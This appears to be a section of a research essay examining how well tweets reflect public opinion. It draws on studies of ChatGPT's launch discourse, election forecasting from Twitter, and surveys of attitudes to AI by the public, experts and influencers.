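Japanese tweets also provide the best evidence of how much the mix of people in the conversation changed. For *Investigating Quantitative-Qualitative Topical Preference*, Fukuma, Noda and colleagues (2023) collected 811,050 Japanese tweets, including retweets, from 30 November 2022 to 20 February 2023. They split the 255,569 users into early and late groups at 31 December, when few new people were joining.

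Their figures imply that about 89,000 people had posted about ChatGPT before that date, and only 36,736 of them (41%) did so again by 20 February. In those later weeks, they made up just 18% of the people posting, alongside 166,394 newcomers. A change this large in who was posting could have shifted the average stance, at least in Japan, but only if the newcomers' views differed from those of the people they joined or replaced. Fukuma and colleagues did not measure stance.

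They compared what early and late users wrote about, using only posts from 31 December onwards so that both groups were reacting to the same news. This avoids the problem with the launch study's entry-day model, because any difference between the groups must come from the people rather than the date.

Fukuma and colleagues excluded retweets, used software to sort the other posts into topics, and removed topics that a few users dominated. Of the remaining 351 topics, they examined the 16 on which the two groups' attention differed most. Early users wrote relatively more about what was coming next, such as GPT-4, DeepMind's planned chatbot Sparrow, and the idea of combining ChatGPT with the calculating program Wolfram Alpha. Late users wrote relatively more about using ChatGPT in spreadsheets and note-taking software, and for blogging and cold emails. The late group's distinctive topics also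 included advertisements for essay-writing services and cryptocurrency news, so some late users were apparently trying to sell something.

Both early and late users criticized ChatGPT. One of the early group's distinctive topics was ChatGPT's inaccurate answers, and one of the late group's was its trouble with numbers. The Japanese evidence therefore supports the idea that later users had different interests, but not that they were more hostile.

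Late users also covered a wider range of views within each topic. Fukuma and colleagues placed the posts on each topic along a line chosen to separate the two groups as far as possible, then measured how much of the occupied part each group covered. On average, late users covered 82% and early users 60%. The difference remained when the researchers compared topics in which the groups had similar shares of the posts. A group with more varied views may well be less uniformly enthusiastic, but the variety could also come from different kinds of enthusiasm.

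The paper also states that early users wrote more tweets than late users on 88% of the topics, which is hard to accept because late users wrote more than twice as many tweets in total (131,170 against 56,568, excluding retweets). Both can be true only if late users wrote far more tweets than early users on the remaining topics, or far more that fitted no topic.

### Following the same people

To find out whether people changed their minds, a researcher would take everyone who tweeted about ChatGPT in both December and January and subtract each person's average stance in December from their average in January. The mean of these differences is the average change among people who tweeted in both months. The researcher could then work out how much of the overall change came from these people, from newcomers, and from people who stopped tweeting about ChatGPT. A regression model can do much the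 same with exact dates by giving each user their own baseline, so that only changes within a user count towards the trend.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues could use the launch study's data to check whether the same users became more critical, because they have the author, date and stance of almost every tweet. Even if only one user in twenty posted in both months, that would be about 80,000 people.

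The analysis should compare tweets on similar topics, since a user who switches from tweeting about poems to tweeting about homework may sound more critical without having changed their mind. It should also include all the early users, not only the enthusiastic ones. The classifier sometimes labels a neutral tweet as favourable, so users chosen because their first tweets were labelled favourable will probably look less favourable the next time, even if their views haven't changed.

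People who stop posting are a harder problem. More than half of the early Japanese users did not post about ChatGPT again after December. Some had presumably lost interest, but others may have been disappointed, and a comparison of December and January tweets leaves them out. If there were many of them, the comparison would understate how many people had changed their minds.

No published study seems to have followed the same Twitter users to see whether their attitudes to ChatGPT changed. Miyazaki and colleagues came closest. They sampled 100 users from each of 30 occupations and collected their tweets with the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence from the 60 days before and after each user first mentioned a generative AI system. More users tweeted about AI after that first mention, but the average sentiment did not change.

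This is some evidence against a sudden change of opinion in either direction. But Miyazaki and colleagues averaged all the users who tweeted on a given day, so the averages before and after the first mention may include different people. They also measured sentiment about AI in general rather than about ChatGPT, and looked for an immediate jump, so they could easily have missed someone who was enthusiastic for two weeks and then grew tired of invented facts.

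When Miyazaki and colleagues examined each occupation separately, sentiment jumped for three of the 30: illustrators, content creators and data scientists. The result for illustrators is surprising, given how much they disliked image generators in the same study. The researchers suggest that illustrators may have admired the systems at first and turned against them once copyright became an issue, which would be a real change of mind. The jump among illustrators may also be due to chance, since 30 tests at the usual 5% threshold will produce one or two false positives on average.

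Another approach is to study a fixed group of people. Lewis, Markowitz and Bunquin (2024), in *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots*, analysed nearly a million tweets by journalists at major American news outlets and found that their tone became more positive after ChatGPT's launch. Newcomers from other occupations can't explain this change. But tweets from before the launch couldn't be about ChatGPT, so the comparison only measures the journalists' general tone, which also depends on everything else in the news. It also can't show whether they later became less favourable towards ChatGPT.

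Researchers have followed individual Twitter users' opinions on other subjects. *Winds of Change* (2021), a study of tweets about vaccines, identified users whose stance changed between periods and examined which accounts those users followed. The mix of vaccine supporters and opponents among these accounts had also changed considerably. The study shows that researchers can observe changes of stance in tweets, but it can't establish whether the new contacts changed people's minds or people sought out contacts who agreed with their new views.

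Surveys that question the same people repeatedly are better suited to measuring persuasion, because people answer whether or not they feel like posting. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports answers from 114 people at three points over more than a year. Their average score for positive attitudes to AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65, and for negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17. Newcomers can't account for these changes, because the same people answered each time. Subtracting the negative score from the positive one gives a slight improvement, from 0.39 to 0.48, which hides the weakening of both attitudes. The stance scale in the launch study has the same limitation, because it treats praise and criticism as opposites instead of measuring each separately.

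Even these studies can suffer from composition effects when people drop out. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a study of AI in museums, began with 23 interviewees in 2023, but only 19 remained by 2026. The only two collection researchers had left before the 2025 interviews, and one had been among the strongest critics of AI. Resistance to AI seemed to soften over the years, and the paper acknowledges that their departure may be part of the reason.

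## How well do political tweets match surveys?

Researchers have compared tweets with surveys more often in politics than in any other field. Pollsters ask about the same debates, speeches and candidates that people tweet about, and researchers can later check both against the election result.

Someone who tweets about a politician may be expressing an opinion they would also give a pollster. But they may only have noticed the politician, or be passing on news. Counting tweets can replace a survey only if most of the tweets express opinions and the people expressing them resemble the population.

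### Eight events in American politics

*Twitter Reaction to Events Often at Odds with Overall Public Opinion* (Mitchell and Hitlin, 2013), a Pew Research Center study, compared national polls with the tone of tweets about eight events, most of them in 2012. Mitchell and Hitlin collected no more than three days of tweets for each event and used software to classify them. The table shows the four events for which they give figures from both sources.

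| Event | Survey (favourable / unfavourable) | Twitter (favourable / unfavourable) |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling against California's ban on same-sex marriage | 33% / 44% | 46% / 8% |
| Barack Obama's re-election | 52% / 45% | 77% / 23% |
| Supreme Court ruling upholding Obama's health care law | 36% / 40% | Roughly even among those taking a side |
| Obama's 2012 State of the Union address | 42% / 27% | 21% / 40% |

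Tweets matched the polls on only two of the eight events: the health care ruling and Mitt Romney's choice of Paul Ryan as his running mate. The choice of Ryan drew more criticism than praise in both tweets and polls. After the first debate between Obama and Romney, most voters told pollsters that Romney had performed better, but the tweets were much more critical of him. Supporters sometimes concede that their candidate lost a debate, as many of Nixon's must have done after his first debate with Kennedy in 1960. People who tweet during a debate may be less willing to concede this, since they are often cheering for their side in front of others.

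Twitter's users leaned Democratic at the time, which could explain the reactions to the debate, the election and the same-sex marriage ruling. Among adults who posted news on Twitter, 57% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 46% of the public. But that lean can't explain why Obama's State of the Union and second inaugural addresses drew less favorable reactions on Twitter than in the polls.

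Mitchell and Hitlin's explanation is that different people tweet about different events. Users posted nearly 14 million tweets in the two days after Obama's re-election and more than five million about the first debate, but far fewer about the same-sex marriage ruling. Those who did tweet about the ruling presumably cared a lot about it, and its supporters had just won. Mitchell and Hitlin did not identify the people behind the tweets, so this is an inference from the numbers. Some of the tweets were also by teenagers and foreigners, whom the polls left out.

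These tweets expressed opinions, but whose opinions they were depended on the event, so a researcher can't measure Twitter's bias once and subtract it every time. With tweets about only one event, such as a product launch, a researcher can't even tell from the tweets alone whether they are more or less favourable than public opinion.

### How users vote and who does the talking

Surveys can also ask whether people use Twitter, which separates the effect of who has an account from the effect of who posts. *Twitter and Facebook are not representative of the general population* (Mellon and Prosser, 2017) does this with a probability sample of the British population. Number Cruncher's *We knew social media wasn't representative, but these numbers are incredible* gives the figures from the British Election Study, which Mellon and Prosser used, along with newer ones.

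| Vote | Twitter users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 general election | Labour 37%, Conservative 31% | Labour 31%, Conservative 38% |
| 2016 EU referendum | Remain 68%, Leave 32% | Remain 46%, Leave 54% |
| 2017 general election | Labour 54%, Conservative 27% | Labour 39%, Conservative 45% |

Labour's lead over the Conservatives was 13 points higher among Twitter users than among non-users in 2015, and 33 points higher in 2017. Mellon and Prosser attributed the 2015 gap to the demographics of Twitter's users. When Prosser repeated the analysis with the 2017 data, demographics, especially age, still explained the gap. Younger people, who were overrepresented on Twitter, had swung towards Labour. There was no sign that Twitter had attracted left-wing people or driven others away between 2015 and 2017.

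On this evidence, a 25-year-old on Twitter voted much like a 25-year-old who had never used it. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to correct a sample statistically, but tweets rarely show a user's age, and a correction based on the size of the political gap in 2015 would have been far too small two years later. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in 2019 that Twitter users were somewhat more likely than other adults to see racial and gender inequality in society, but that their views on some other subjects were not dramatically different.

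A researcher who knows how users vote may still find that their posts lean the other way. In Britain in 2019, according to the Hansard Society's *People who use social media for politics skew Labour and Remain*, people who used social media for politics were disproportionately Labour supporters and Remainers. Yet before that year's European elections, users shared Brexit Party content more than content from all the Remain parties combined.

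In *Understanding the political representativeness of Twitter users* (2014), Barberá and Rivero studied who tweeted about two other campaigns, the Spanish election of 2011 and the American presidential election of 2012. They collected nearly 70 million tweets that mentioned either of the two main candidates in the last 70 days of each campaign, then examined random samples of 12,000 Spanish and 50,000 American users in detail. Most of those who tweeted about politics were men, and people in cities were over-represented.

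In both countries, the users were split almost evenly between left and right, but those furthest from the centre tweeted, retweeted and replied more, so they produced most of the discussion. Spanish conservatives retweeted at a much higher rate than people on the left, and American conservatives were more active in general. How much the most active users dominated the discussion also varied with campaign events.

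A sample split evenly between left and right can still heavily overrepresent people at the extremes. For example, a sample might have 50 users, ten at each of five positions from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). If those at the two ends post ten times each and everyone else posts twice, the average position is zero for both users and posts, but the 40% of users at the ends write 77% of the posts. A researcher who checked only the average would miss this and greatly overestimate how divided the public is.

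### The election the Pirates won

In 2010, Andranik Tumasjan and colleagues reported that each party's share of mentions on Twitter had closely matched its share of the vote in the 2009 German federal election. They counted tweets mentioning six parties between 13 August and 19 September, eight days before the vote. The two shares differed by an average of 1.65 percentage points. The researchers concluded that Twitter came "close to traditional election polls".

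Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the count with tweets they had collected themselves. With the same six parties and the same dates, they got an even smaller average error, 1.51 points. Then they added the Pirate Party, whose supporters dominated political Twitter in Germany that year. It had 34.8% of all mentions, compared with 18.6% for the Christian Democrats, so by Tumasjan and colleagues' reasoning it should have led the next government. It won 2.1% of the votes cast for the seven parties, and including it raised the average error to more than nine points.

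Tweets don't provide an independent forecast if the forecaster needs opinion polls to decide which parties to count. Leaving out the Pirates because nobody expected them to enter parliament has this problem, since people presumably knew that from polls. The choice of dates also mattered, though much less. The average error for the original six parties rose from 1.51 to 2.13 points when Jungherr and colleagues extended the count to election day, and it was 3.34 points when they used only the three days up to 19 September.

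*A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) reviewed this and other attempts to forecast elections. Researchers had made all of these "predictions" after the election, when they already knew the result. Half of the 14 attempts succeeded. That is a poor record, especially in the United States, where incumbents win re-election about nine times in ten and a forecaster could do well by always picking them.

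Gayo-Avello suggested comparing each method of predicting vote shares with the simple guess that every party will repeat its previous result. The table gives the average errors in percentage points. Sentiment analysis uses software to judge whether each tweet is positive or negative.

| Election | Repeating the previous result | Counting tweets | Sentiment analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 (some states) | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
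| Germany, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | |
| US state races, 2010 | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
| Ireland, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 (also used polls) |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | |
| Dutch senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 | 2.00 (also used polls) |

Counting tweets beat the simple guess in three elections and lost in three. All three successes came in multiparty European elections, and at least the German one depended on leaving out a party. Journals are more likely to publish successes than failures, so the true record may be worse. Gayo-Avello reports that Tumasjan and colleagues later toned down their conclusions, writing that tweets should complement polls rather than replace them.

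Sentiment analysis did somewhat better, but its errors can be too lopsided to cancel out in a large collection of tweets, as its defenders hoped they would. Gayo-Avello tested this on Americans who had announced their 2008 vote in a tweet. The software was right 88.8% of the time when it classified someone as an Obama supporter, but only 17.7% of the time when it classified someone as a John McCain supporter, partly because few of these users had voted for him.

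### Attention rather than support

Tweet counts may fail as forecasts because they measure how much attention Twitter users pay to a party, which may or may not go along with support, as Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2017) argue in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*. Pollsters ask people to evaluate a party, whereas people tweet in response to a news story, a friend's post, a gaffe or a joke. A party can therefore attract a lot of attention by being in trouble.

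They tested the argument on the next German election, in September 2013, using tweets that mentioned eight parties in the twelve weeks before the vote. Opinion polls missed the parties' results by an average of 1.07 percentage points, and repeating the 2009 results would have missed by 3.58. Predictions based on each party's share of keyword mentions missed by 7.36 points, and those based on its share of hashtag mentions missed by 9.68. The Pirates had 29% of the hashtag mentions and again won about 2% of the vote.

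Counting only favourable tweets made the forecast worse. The average error was 13.08 points when the researchers identified these tweets by reading a 1% sample themselves, 14.79 when they used software, and 16.77 when they counted hashtags such as #cdu+, which German users added to show approval. Since the error was large even with human readers, better software would not have solved the problem. The Pirates and the Alternative for Germany (AfD), then a new party opposed to the euro, had enthusiastic supporters online, and counting praise gave those supporters even more weight than counting mentions did.

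Someone who writes #piraten+ is expressing support, not just attention, so the favourable tweets were misleading mainly because of who wrote them. A Twitter sample can include many tweets that aren't opinions about whom to vote for, while the tweets that are such opinions come from an unusual group of people.

The day-to-day changes are better evidence that mentions measure attention rather than support. Support for the parties hardly moved in the polls that summer, while their mentions on Twitter fluctuated widely. Mentions of the two largest parties rose sharply on 1 September, when Angela Merkel debated Peer Steinbrück. Mentions of the Free Democrats, a small liberal party, peaked on 15 September, when the party unexpectedly failed to win any seats in Bavaria's state parliament. Mentions of the party stayed high for the last week of the campaign as people wondered whether it would also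 win no seats nationally, which is what happened.

Jungherr and colleagues also looked for correlations between the polls and the tweets on the same day, the day before and the day after, and found no systematic relationship. But the polls moved little during the campaign, so there was little change for the tweets to match. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that few Germans used Twitter and that tweets might do better in a country where the parties that dominate online also dominate elections. They had no separate measure of attention, such as a survey asking people what they had been following, and matched the peaks to events by inspection. Their evidence that tweets measure attention is therefore weaker than their evidence that tweets don't measure support.

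Counts of tweets that mention a candidate can be misleading even when they match the polls. Bovet, Morone and Makse (2016) point out in *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* that an early study of the 2008 American campaign found a correlation of 0.79 between the number of tweets mentioning Obama and his standing in the polls (a correlation of 1 means that two series move exactly together). But the number of tweets mentioning McCain also correlated with higher ratings for Obama. Both counts probably rose because people talked about the election more as it approached, while Obama happened to be rising in the polls.

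### What Germans worried about and what they tweeted about

If tweets measure attention, the next questions are whose attention it is and how much of it follows the news. *Characterizing Political Talk on Twitter* (Posegga and Jungherr, 2019) compared the issues that came up on Twitter during the 2013 German campaign with those in the news and those on the public's mind.

The data on the public came from a survey in which 7,882 people named the two most pressing political problems in Germany. The media data came from an analysis of six national newspapers and the main news programmes on four television channels. The Twitter data consisted of about 39 million messages, all those posted over the summer by 98,149 users who had mentioned the campaign and had set the service to German. Three coders sorted the 10,000 most common hashtags into the same categories as the survey answers and news stories.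 Of these, 1,659 referred to a political issue rather than to a party, the campaign or something else.

The table shows the top five issues on each list, with their shares of all mentions.

| List | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Unemployment (8.9%) | The euro (8.6%) | Education (5.0%) | Minimum wage (4.0%) | Pensions (3.6%) |
| Newspapers | NSA scandal (12.2%) | War in Syria (4.4%) | Child abuse (3.0%) | Greek financial crisis (2.8%) | Asylum policy (2.5%) |
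| Television | NSA scandal (15.1%) | War in Syria (8.4%) | Drones (3.5%) | Motorway tolls (3.1%) | Revolution in Egypt (2.8%) |
| Twitter | NSA scandal (25.6%) | Government surveillance (4.9%) | Revolution in Egypt (4.9%) | War in Syria (4.7%) | Gustl Mollath (3.5%) |

The scandal over the US National Security Agency's vast spying made up a quarter of all issue mentions on Twitter, about twice its share in the newspapers, but it wasn't among the survey's top ten problems. Altogether, nearly 30% of the hashtag mentions concerned the internet in some way. None of the survey's top five issues was among the top ten on Twitter.

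Posegga and Jungherr then compared the full rankings. Twitter's ranking correlated at 0.12 with the survey's, 0.46 with the newspapers' and 0.40 with television's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The coders often disagreed about what a hashtag referred to, which probably lowered all three correlations. Twitter's ranking was no closer to the survey's on particular days than over the summer as a whole.

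Tweets correlated only weakly with the survey (0.12), but so did television (0.08) and newspapers (0.31). When asked to name the country's most pressing problem, people tend to choose something that has worried them for years, while news programmes and tweets are mostly about what happened that day. Someone can worry about their pension all summer without typing #pensions. Part of the gap between tweets and survey answers therefore comes from the survey question, and would remain even if every German had been tweeting.

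Twitter only partly echoed the news. Its issues matched those in newspapers less closely than television's issues did (0.46 against 0.65), and some had started online. German journalists had neglected the wrongful imprisonment of a man named Gustl Mollath until, by some accounts, people on Twitter drew attention to it. Transport policy ranked sixth on Twitter because of two building projects that had provoked campaigns there, Berlin's new airport and Stuttgart's railway station.

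The timing of tweets followed the press closely on some subjects and loosely on others. Daily mentions on Twitter and in newspapers had a correlation of 0.83 for the Syrian war and 0.50 for the NSA scandal. For most other issues, the link was weak or there were too few days to tell. Posegga and Jungherr suggest that journalists, survey respondents and Twitter users may each have reacted in their own way to the same events rather than copying one another. If so, the tweets show what a politically vocal and internet-minded group noticed that summer, but are poor evidence of what Germans wanted the next government to do.

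### Trends that followed the polls

Some comparisons have found a closer match. The early study of 2008 also found that the tone of tweets containing the word "jobs" rose and fell with surveys of consumer confidence, with a correlation of 0.73. The British commentator Mark Pack notes in *Political views of Twitter users do not match the wider population* that the views of a skewed group can still move in the same direction as everyone else's. A sample that misstates the level of opinion can therefore still show when opinion changes.

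The best example is the 2016 American election. Bovet and colleagues collected 171 million tweets by 11 million users that mentioned Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump between June and election day. Using hashtags that clearly took a side, they trained a program to classify each tweet as supporting Clinton or Trump, rather than counting mentions or judging whether a tweet sounded positive. Each user counted once a day, for whichever candidate most of their tweets that day favoured.

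The resulting trend, averaged over 13 days, had a correlation of 0.93 with the New York Times average of national polls and preceded it by about ten days. To guard against fitting the data after the fact, the researchers also trained the whole method on tweets from before September and used it to forecast the poll average one week ahead, up to the election. The typical error was 0.40 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for assuming the polls would stay at their summer average and 1.19 for extending their recent trend. A simple count of users mentioning each candidate agreed poorly with the polls and mostly put Clinton behind.

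The method still needed polls, because the researchers had to rescale the Twitter figures to match them. A ten-point swing on Twitter corresponded to less than two points in the poll average. Without that conversion, the Twitter data could have shown that Clinton was gaining, but not by how much or whether she was ahead. The leader on Twitter also depended on which users were counted. Over the whole period, 64% of users mostly supported Clinton and 28% mostly supported Trump, but Trump's supporters tweeted more often, and he led among the most active users.

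Bovet and colleagues also found that few of the swings in the trend came from people being won over. The number of Trump supporters tweeting each day was fairly steady, while Clinton's supporters tweeted in large numbers during conventions and debates and much less afterwards. When the FBI director announced on 28 October that investigators had found new emails that might be relevant to the Clinton inquiry, Trump's share on Twitter jumped, mainly because fewer Clinton supporters were tweeting. This is a composition effect, and similar ones could have made the conversation about ChatGPT more negative.

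It is surprising that such a trend matches the polls so well. Enthusiasm on Twitter may rise and fall with real support. But Bovet and colleagues warn that the polls may have had a similar problem, since a disheartened supporter who stops tweeting may also not feel like talking to a pollster. If so, the tweets and the polls would match, but both would exaggerate how much opinion had changed. So even a correlation of 0.93 with the polls doesn't show whether tweets measure opinion or the mood of one side's supporters.

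A 2018 study by Josh Pasek and colleagues found that Twitter and surveys lead to similar conclusions only under particular conditions. Understanding Society, a British survey that follows the same households for years, cites the study and suggests that the two correspond better over longer periods. That is plausible, since a burst of tweets about a gaffe lasts a few days and hardly affects a yearly average. Better agreement over a year is less helpful to someone who wants to know how people reacted in the first week.

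Newer methods tend to sample users rather than tweets. *PoSSUM* (2025), for example, describes a way to poll American X users with language models, designed for the 2024 presidential election. The method finds users through randomly selected trending topics as well as political searches, so the pool isn't limited to people already arguing about the election.

Even when people on X answer a poll question, the results can differ widely from those of traditional polls. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) gathered more than fifty polls that users ran on the platform after the governing coalition collapsed in November 2024. On average, 44% of respondents chose the AfD, 38% the Greens, 12% the Christian Democrats and 6% the Social Democrats. In traditional polls, the Christian Democrats led the AfD by about eight points.

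People who voted in these polls were stating a preference between parties, so the error comes from who saw the polls and chose to vote, not from mistaking attention for support. The direction of the error has also changed since Twitter overstated support for Obama and Labour. Similarly, Törnberg found that Americans' political posting on the platform had shifted from Democrats towards Republicans by 2024. But X had not simply moved to the right, because the Greens came second in the polls. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, the two parties nearest the centre, had 18% between them.

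## How well do tweets about AI match surveys about AI?

Researchers can only compare tweets about AI with surveys, because there is no equivalent of the election results they can use to check political tweets. Survey results about AI differ widely depending on the questions.

### The first weeks of ChatGPT

Rauchfleisch and colleagues classed 30.6% of the tweets in the launch study as favourable to ChatGPT and 51.0% as neutral, which leaves 18.4% unfavourable. In the closest survey, Pew Research Center asked American adults in December 2022 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Only 15% were more excited than concerned, while 38% were more concerned than excited and 46% felt both equally. Of the tweets that took a side, 62% were favourable, but only 28% of the Americans who leaned one way were more excited.

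The two figures come from the same period but measure different things, so the 34-point gap between them is not the size of Twitter's bias. Pew asked about AI in general, when ChatGPT was two weeks old and many respondents had probably not heard of it. Someone could enjoy the chatbot and still worry about where AI was heading. Pew also surveyed only Americans, who wrote about a quarter of the tweets that Rauchfleisch and colleagues could assign to a country, and it counted each person once.

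The middle categories don't match either. Pew's middle category consists of people with mixed feelings, whereas a neutral tweet may be a news link or a tip with no opinion in it. Rauchfleisch and colleagues could bring their sample closer to Pew's by using only American users and weighting each user equally, but they would still be comparing a stance on one product with a feeling about a whole technology.

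Tweets were nevertheless a poor guide to how Americans felt about AI. Miyazaki and colleagues found that tweets about generative AI were mostly positive and described this as the sentiment of "the general public". They noted that it seemed to conflict with media reports that people were terrified. Pew's question gives no sign that respondents were terrified, but more than twice as many leaned towards concern as towards excitement.

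Tweets and surveys also moved in opposite directions. By Pew's next survey, in the summer of 2023, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI had risen from 38% to 52%, the largest change in Pew's series. Over roughly the same months, Koonchanok and colleagues saw the negative share of #ChatGPT tweets fall from about 22% to 14%. In the 2016 American election, by contrast, a skewed sample of tweets had at least followed the ups and downs of the polls.

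*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave Swiss survey, found that people in Switzerland, like Americans, became warier of AI after ChatGPT and similar systems became widely available. Perhaps people liked the chatbot more as they got used to it but liked the broader prospect of AI less, or perhaps critics had just stopped using the hashtag.

### What newer surveys found

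Pew has asked its question every year since 2021. The table leaves out the few people who didn't answer.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The small changes since then may be noise, because the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). Comparing tweets from the launch with a recent survey will overstate the gap by about 14 points because the survey was taken too late.

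Many people who worry about AI also use it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults, in which about half said they used chatbots and roughly a quarter said they used them every day. Since only 9% of adults were more excited than concerned in June, at least four in five chatbot users must have been worried, ambivalent or unwilling to say. Such a person might post a clever answer from ChatGPT and also tell a pollster that AI concerns them, and be sincere both times.

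Political party now makes little difference to these worries. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. The shift from Democratic to Republican posters on X therefore should not by itself have changed the tone of posts about AI much, unless the people who post differ from the people Pew surveyed.

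Americans are also more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). A worldwide collection of tweets should therefore look more favourable to AI than a survey of Americans, even if the people tweeting were typical of their countries.

People can seem much keener on AI when a survey asks a different question. The World Values Survey asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. They sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups.

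Even the least enthusiastic of these groups was about evenly split, whereas only one American in ten tells Pew that they are more excited than concerned about AI. Part of the difference arises because the surveys covered different countries, but their questions also measure different things. Someone can consistently think that AI will do humanity more good than harm and still be more concerned than excited about it, as a patient might be about surgery. A researcher who compared the launch tweets with the World Values Survey might conclude that the tweets were not especially favourable.

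### Experts and influencers

The people who build and study AI are much more optimistic about it than the public. In 2024, Pew put its question to 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom it found through AI conferences. It published the results in April 2025 as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public that year, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned.

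Again excluding people who chose the middle answer, 76% of experts were more excited, compared with 18% of the public. The launch tweets were 62% favourable, which is between the two. That is what we would expect from a group with many programmers and consultants, but the dates and questions differ too much for the comparison to be more than suggestive.

The gap between experts and the public existed before ChatGPT. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just finished a graduate course on AI. Most of the students already worked in computing or another technical field. Their support for using AI was 1.17 points higher than the public's on a five-point scale, and almost none of them opposed it. About 45% of the public thought AI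 would benefit them personally.

The size of this gap depended on what the AI was for. The students overwhelmingly favoured using AI for self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and automating work, while the public was divided on these uses. Both groups were wary of autonomous weapons, predictive policing and systems that recommend news and products. A Twitter sample full of technical people could therefore misrepresent public opinion badly on medical AI but hardly at all on autonomous weapons.

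Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, compared the public's hopes and fears about AI with those of influential people in the field. They collected the hopes and fears that 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI had expressed in interviews with the magazine. They then recruited 330 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched them to the population on age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation.

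The participants rated their hope and fear about AI from 0 to 10, and hope averaged 0.8 points higher. (The formula in the paper subtracts hope from fear, which would reverse the result, but in the text and charts positive scores mean more hope than fear.) This picture of the American public is more optimistic than Pew's. People who take part in paid online research may be more comfortable with technology than most, and the participants rated hope and fear separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

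The influencers had given no such ratings, so Moreira and colleagues compared priorities instead. They showed each participant ten pairs of statements, drawn from 20 hopes and 20 fears that influencers had expressed, and asked which mattered more. They used these choices to rank all 40 statements. A group of influencers counted as well aligned with the public if the hopes and fears its members mentioned most often ranked near the top.

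Influencers under 38 were the best aligned, followed by academics and those who weren't billionaires. Older influencers were the worst aligned, and billionaires and people working in Silicon Valley were also poorly aligned. Women and people of colour among the influencers were poorly aligned with their counterparts among the participants, so sharing a background with a group did not make an influencer a good guide to that group's priorities.

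Both groups mentioned lost jobs more than anything else. After that, the influencers talked about privacy and the need for regulation, while the participants talked about better medical care and other social services, as well as misuse and misinformation. Moreira and colleagues suggest that influencers stress regulation to distract from their interest in making money, but interviews can't reveal that motive. *Time* also tailored its questions to each person's achievements, which must have affected the topics that came up.

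None of this involved tweets, but it is relevant because people like these dominate public debate among the unusually influential, and their posts are widely shared. A sample that gives extra weight to such posts may misrepresent the public's priorities as well as its enthusiasm.

### Therapy chatbots and libraries

In December 2022, Pew asked Americans to imagine that they were seeking mental health support, and 79% said they would not want to use an AI chatbot. Haensch (2025), in *It Listens Better Than My Therapist*, analysed more than 10,000 comments on TikTok videos about using chatbots as therapists. Opinions in these comments, by contrast, leaned positive. Nearly 20% of the comments came from people who said they had used a chatbot this way, and those users were overwhelmingly in favour.

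Some opinions may well have changed between Pew's 2022 survey and March 2025, when Haensch collected the TikTok comments. In 2022, hardly anyone had tried to confide in ChatGPT. TikTok's users are also young. Pew surveys only adults, but nearly a third of TikTok's US users are between 10 and 19, according to figures Haensch cites.

But the comments could lean positive even if nobody had changed their mind. The 79% who didn't want such a chatbot may be less likely to comment on a video about therapy chatbots than the 21% who gave some other answer. If the smaller group is four times as likely to comment, it writes just over half of the comments, and if it is ten times as likely, it writes 73%. Such a difference is quite believable, because Haensch found the videos by searching for phrases such as "chatgpt therapist", and TikTok tends to show people videos on subjects they already like. A few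 videos also dominated the discussion. One had 6,046 comments, while half had 24 or fewer.

The comments in Haensch's study are still good evidence of what users value, such as constant availability, low cost and a chance to talk without being judged. The Pew question could not have produced that list. But the comments can't show how many people would want a chatbot therapist, or how many tried one, disliked it and never looked at a video about it.

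Positive talk about AI and health comes from journalists and press officers as well as from people who have used chatbots for support. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 items about language models and health from news sites, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. The tone was generally positive and became more so between December 2022 and December 2024, while Americans grew more worried about AI in general. Risks received little attention on TikTok and Reddit.

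Li, Mandaloju and Chen (2025), in *Exploring Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Libraries*, analysed 112,046 English posts on X about AI in libraries from November 2022 to November 2024. About 45% were negative, compared with 18% of the launch tweets. The surges in posting were related to ethics and intellectual property, and about two-fifths of the posts came from a single month.

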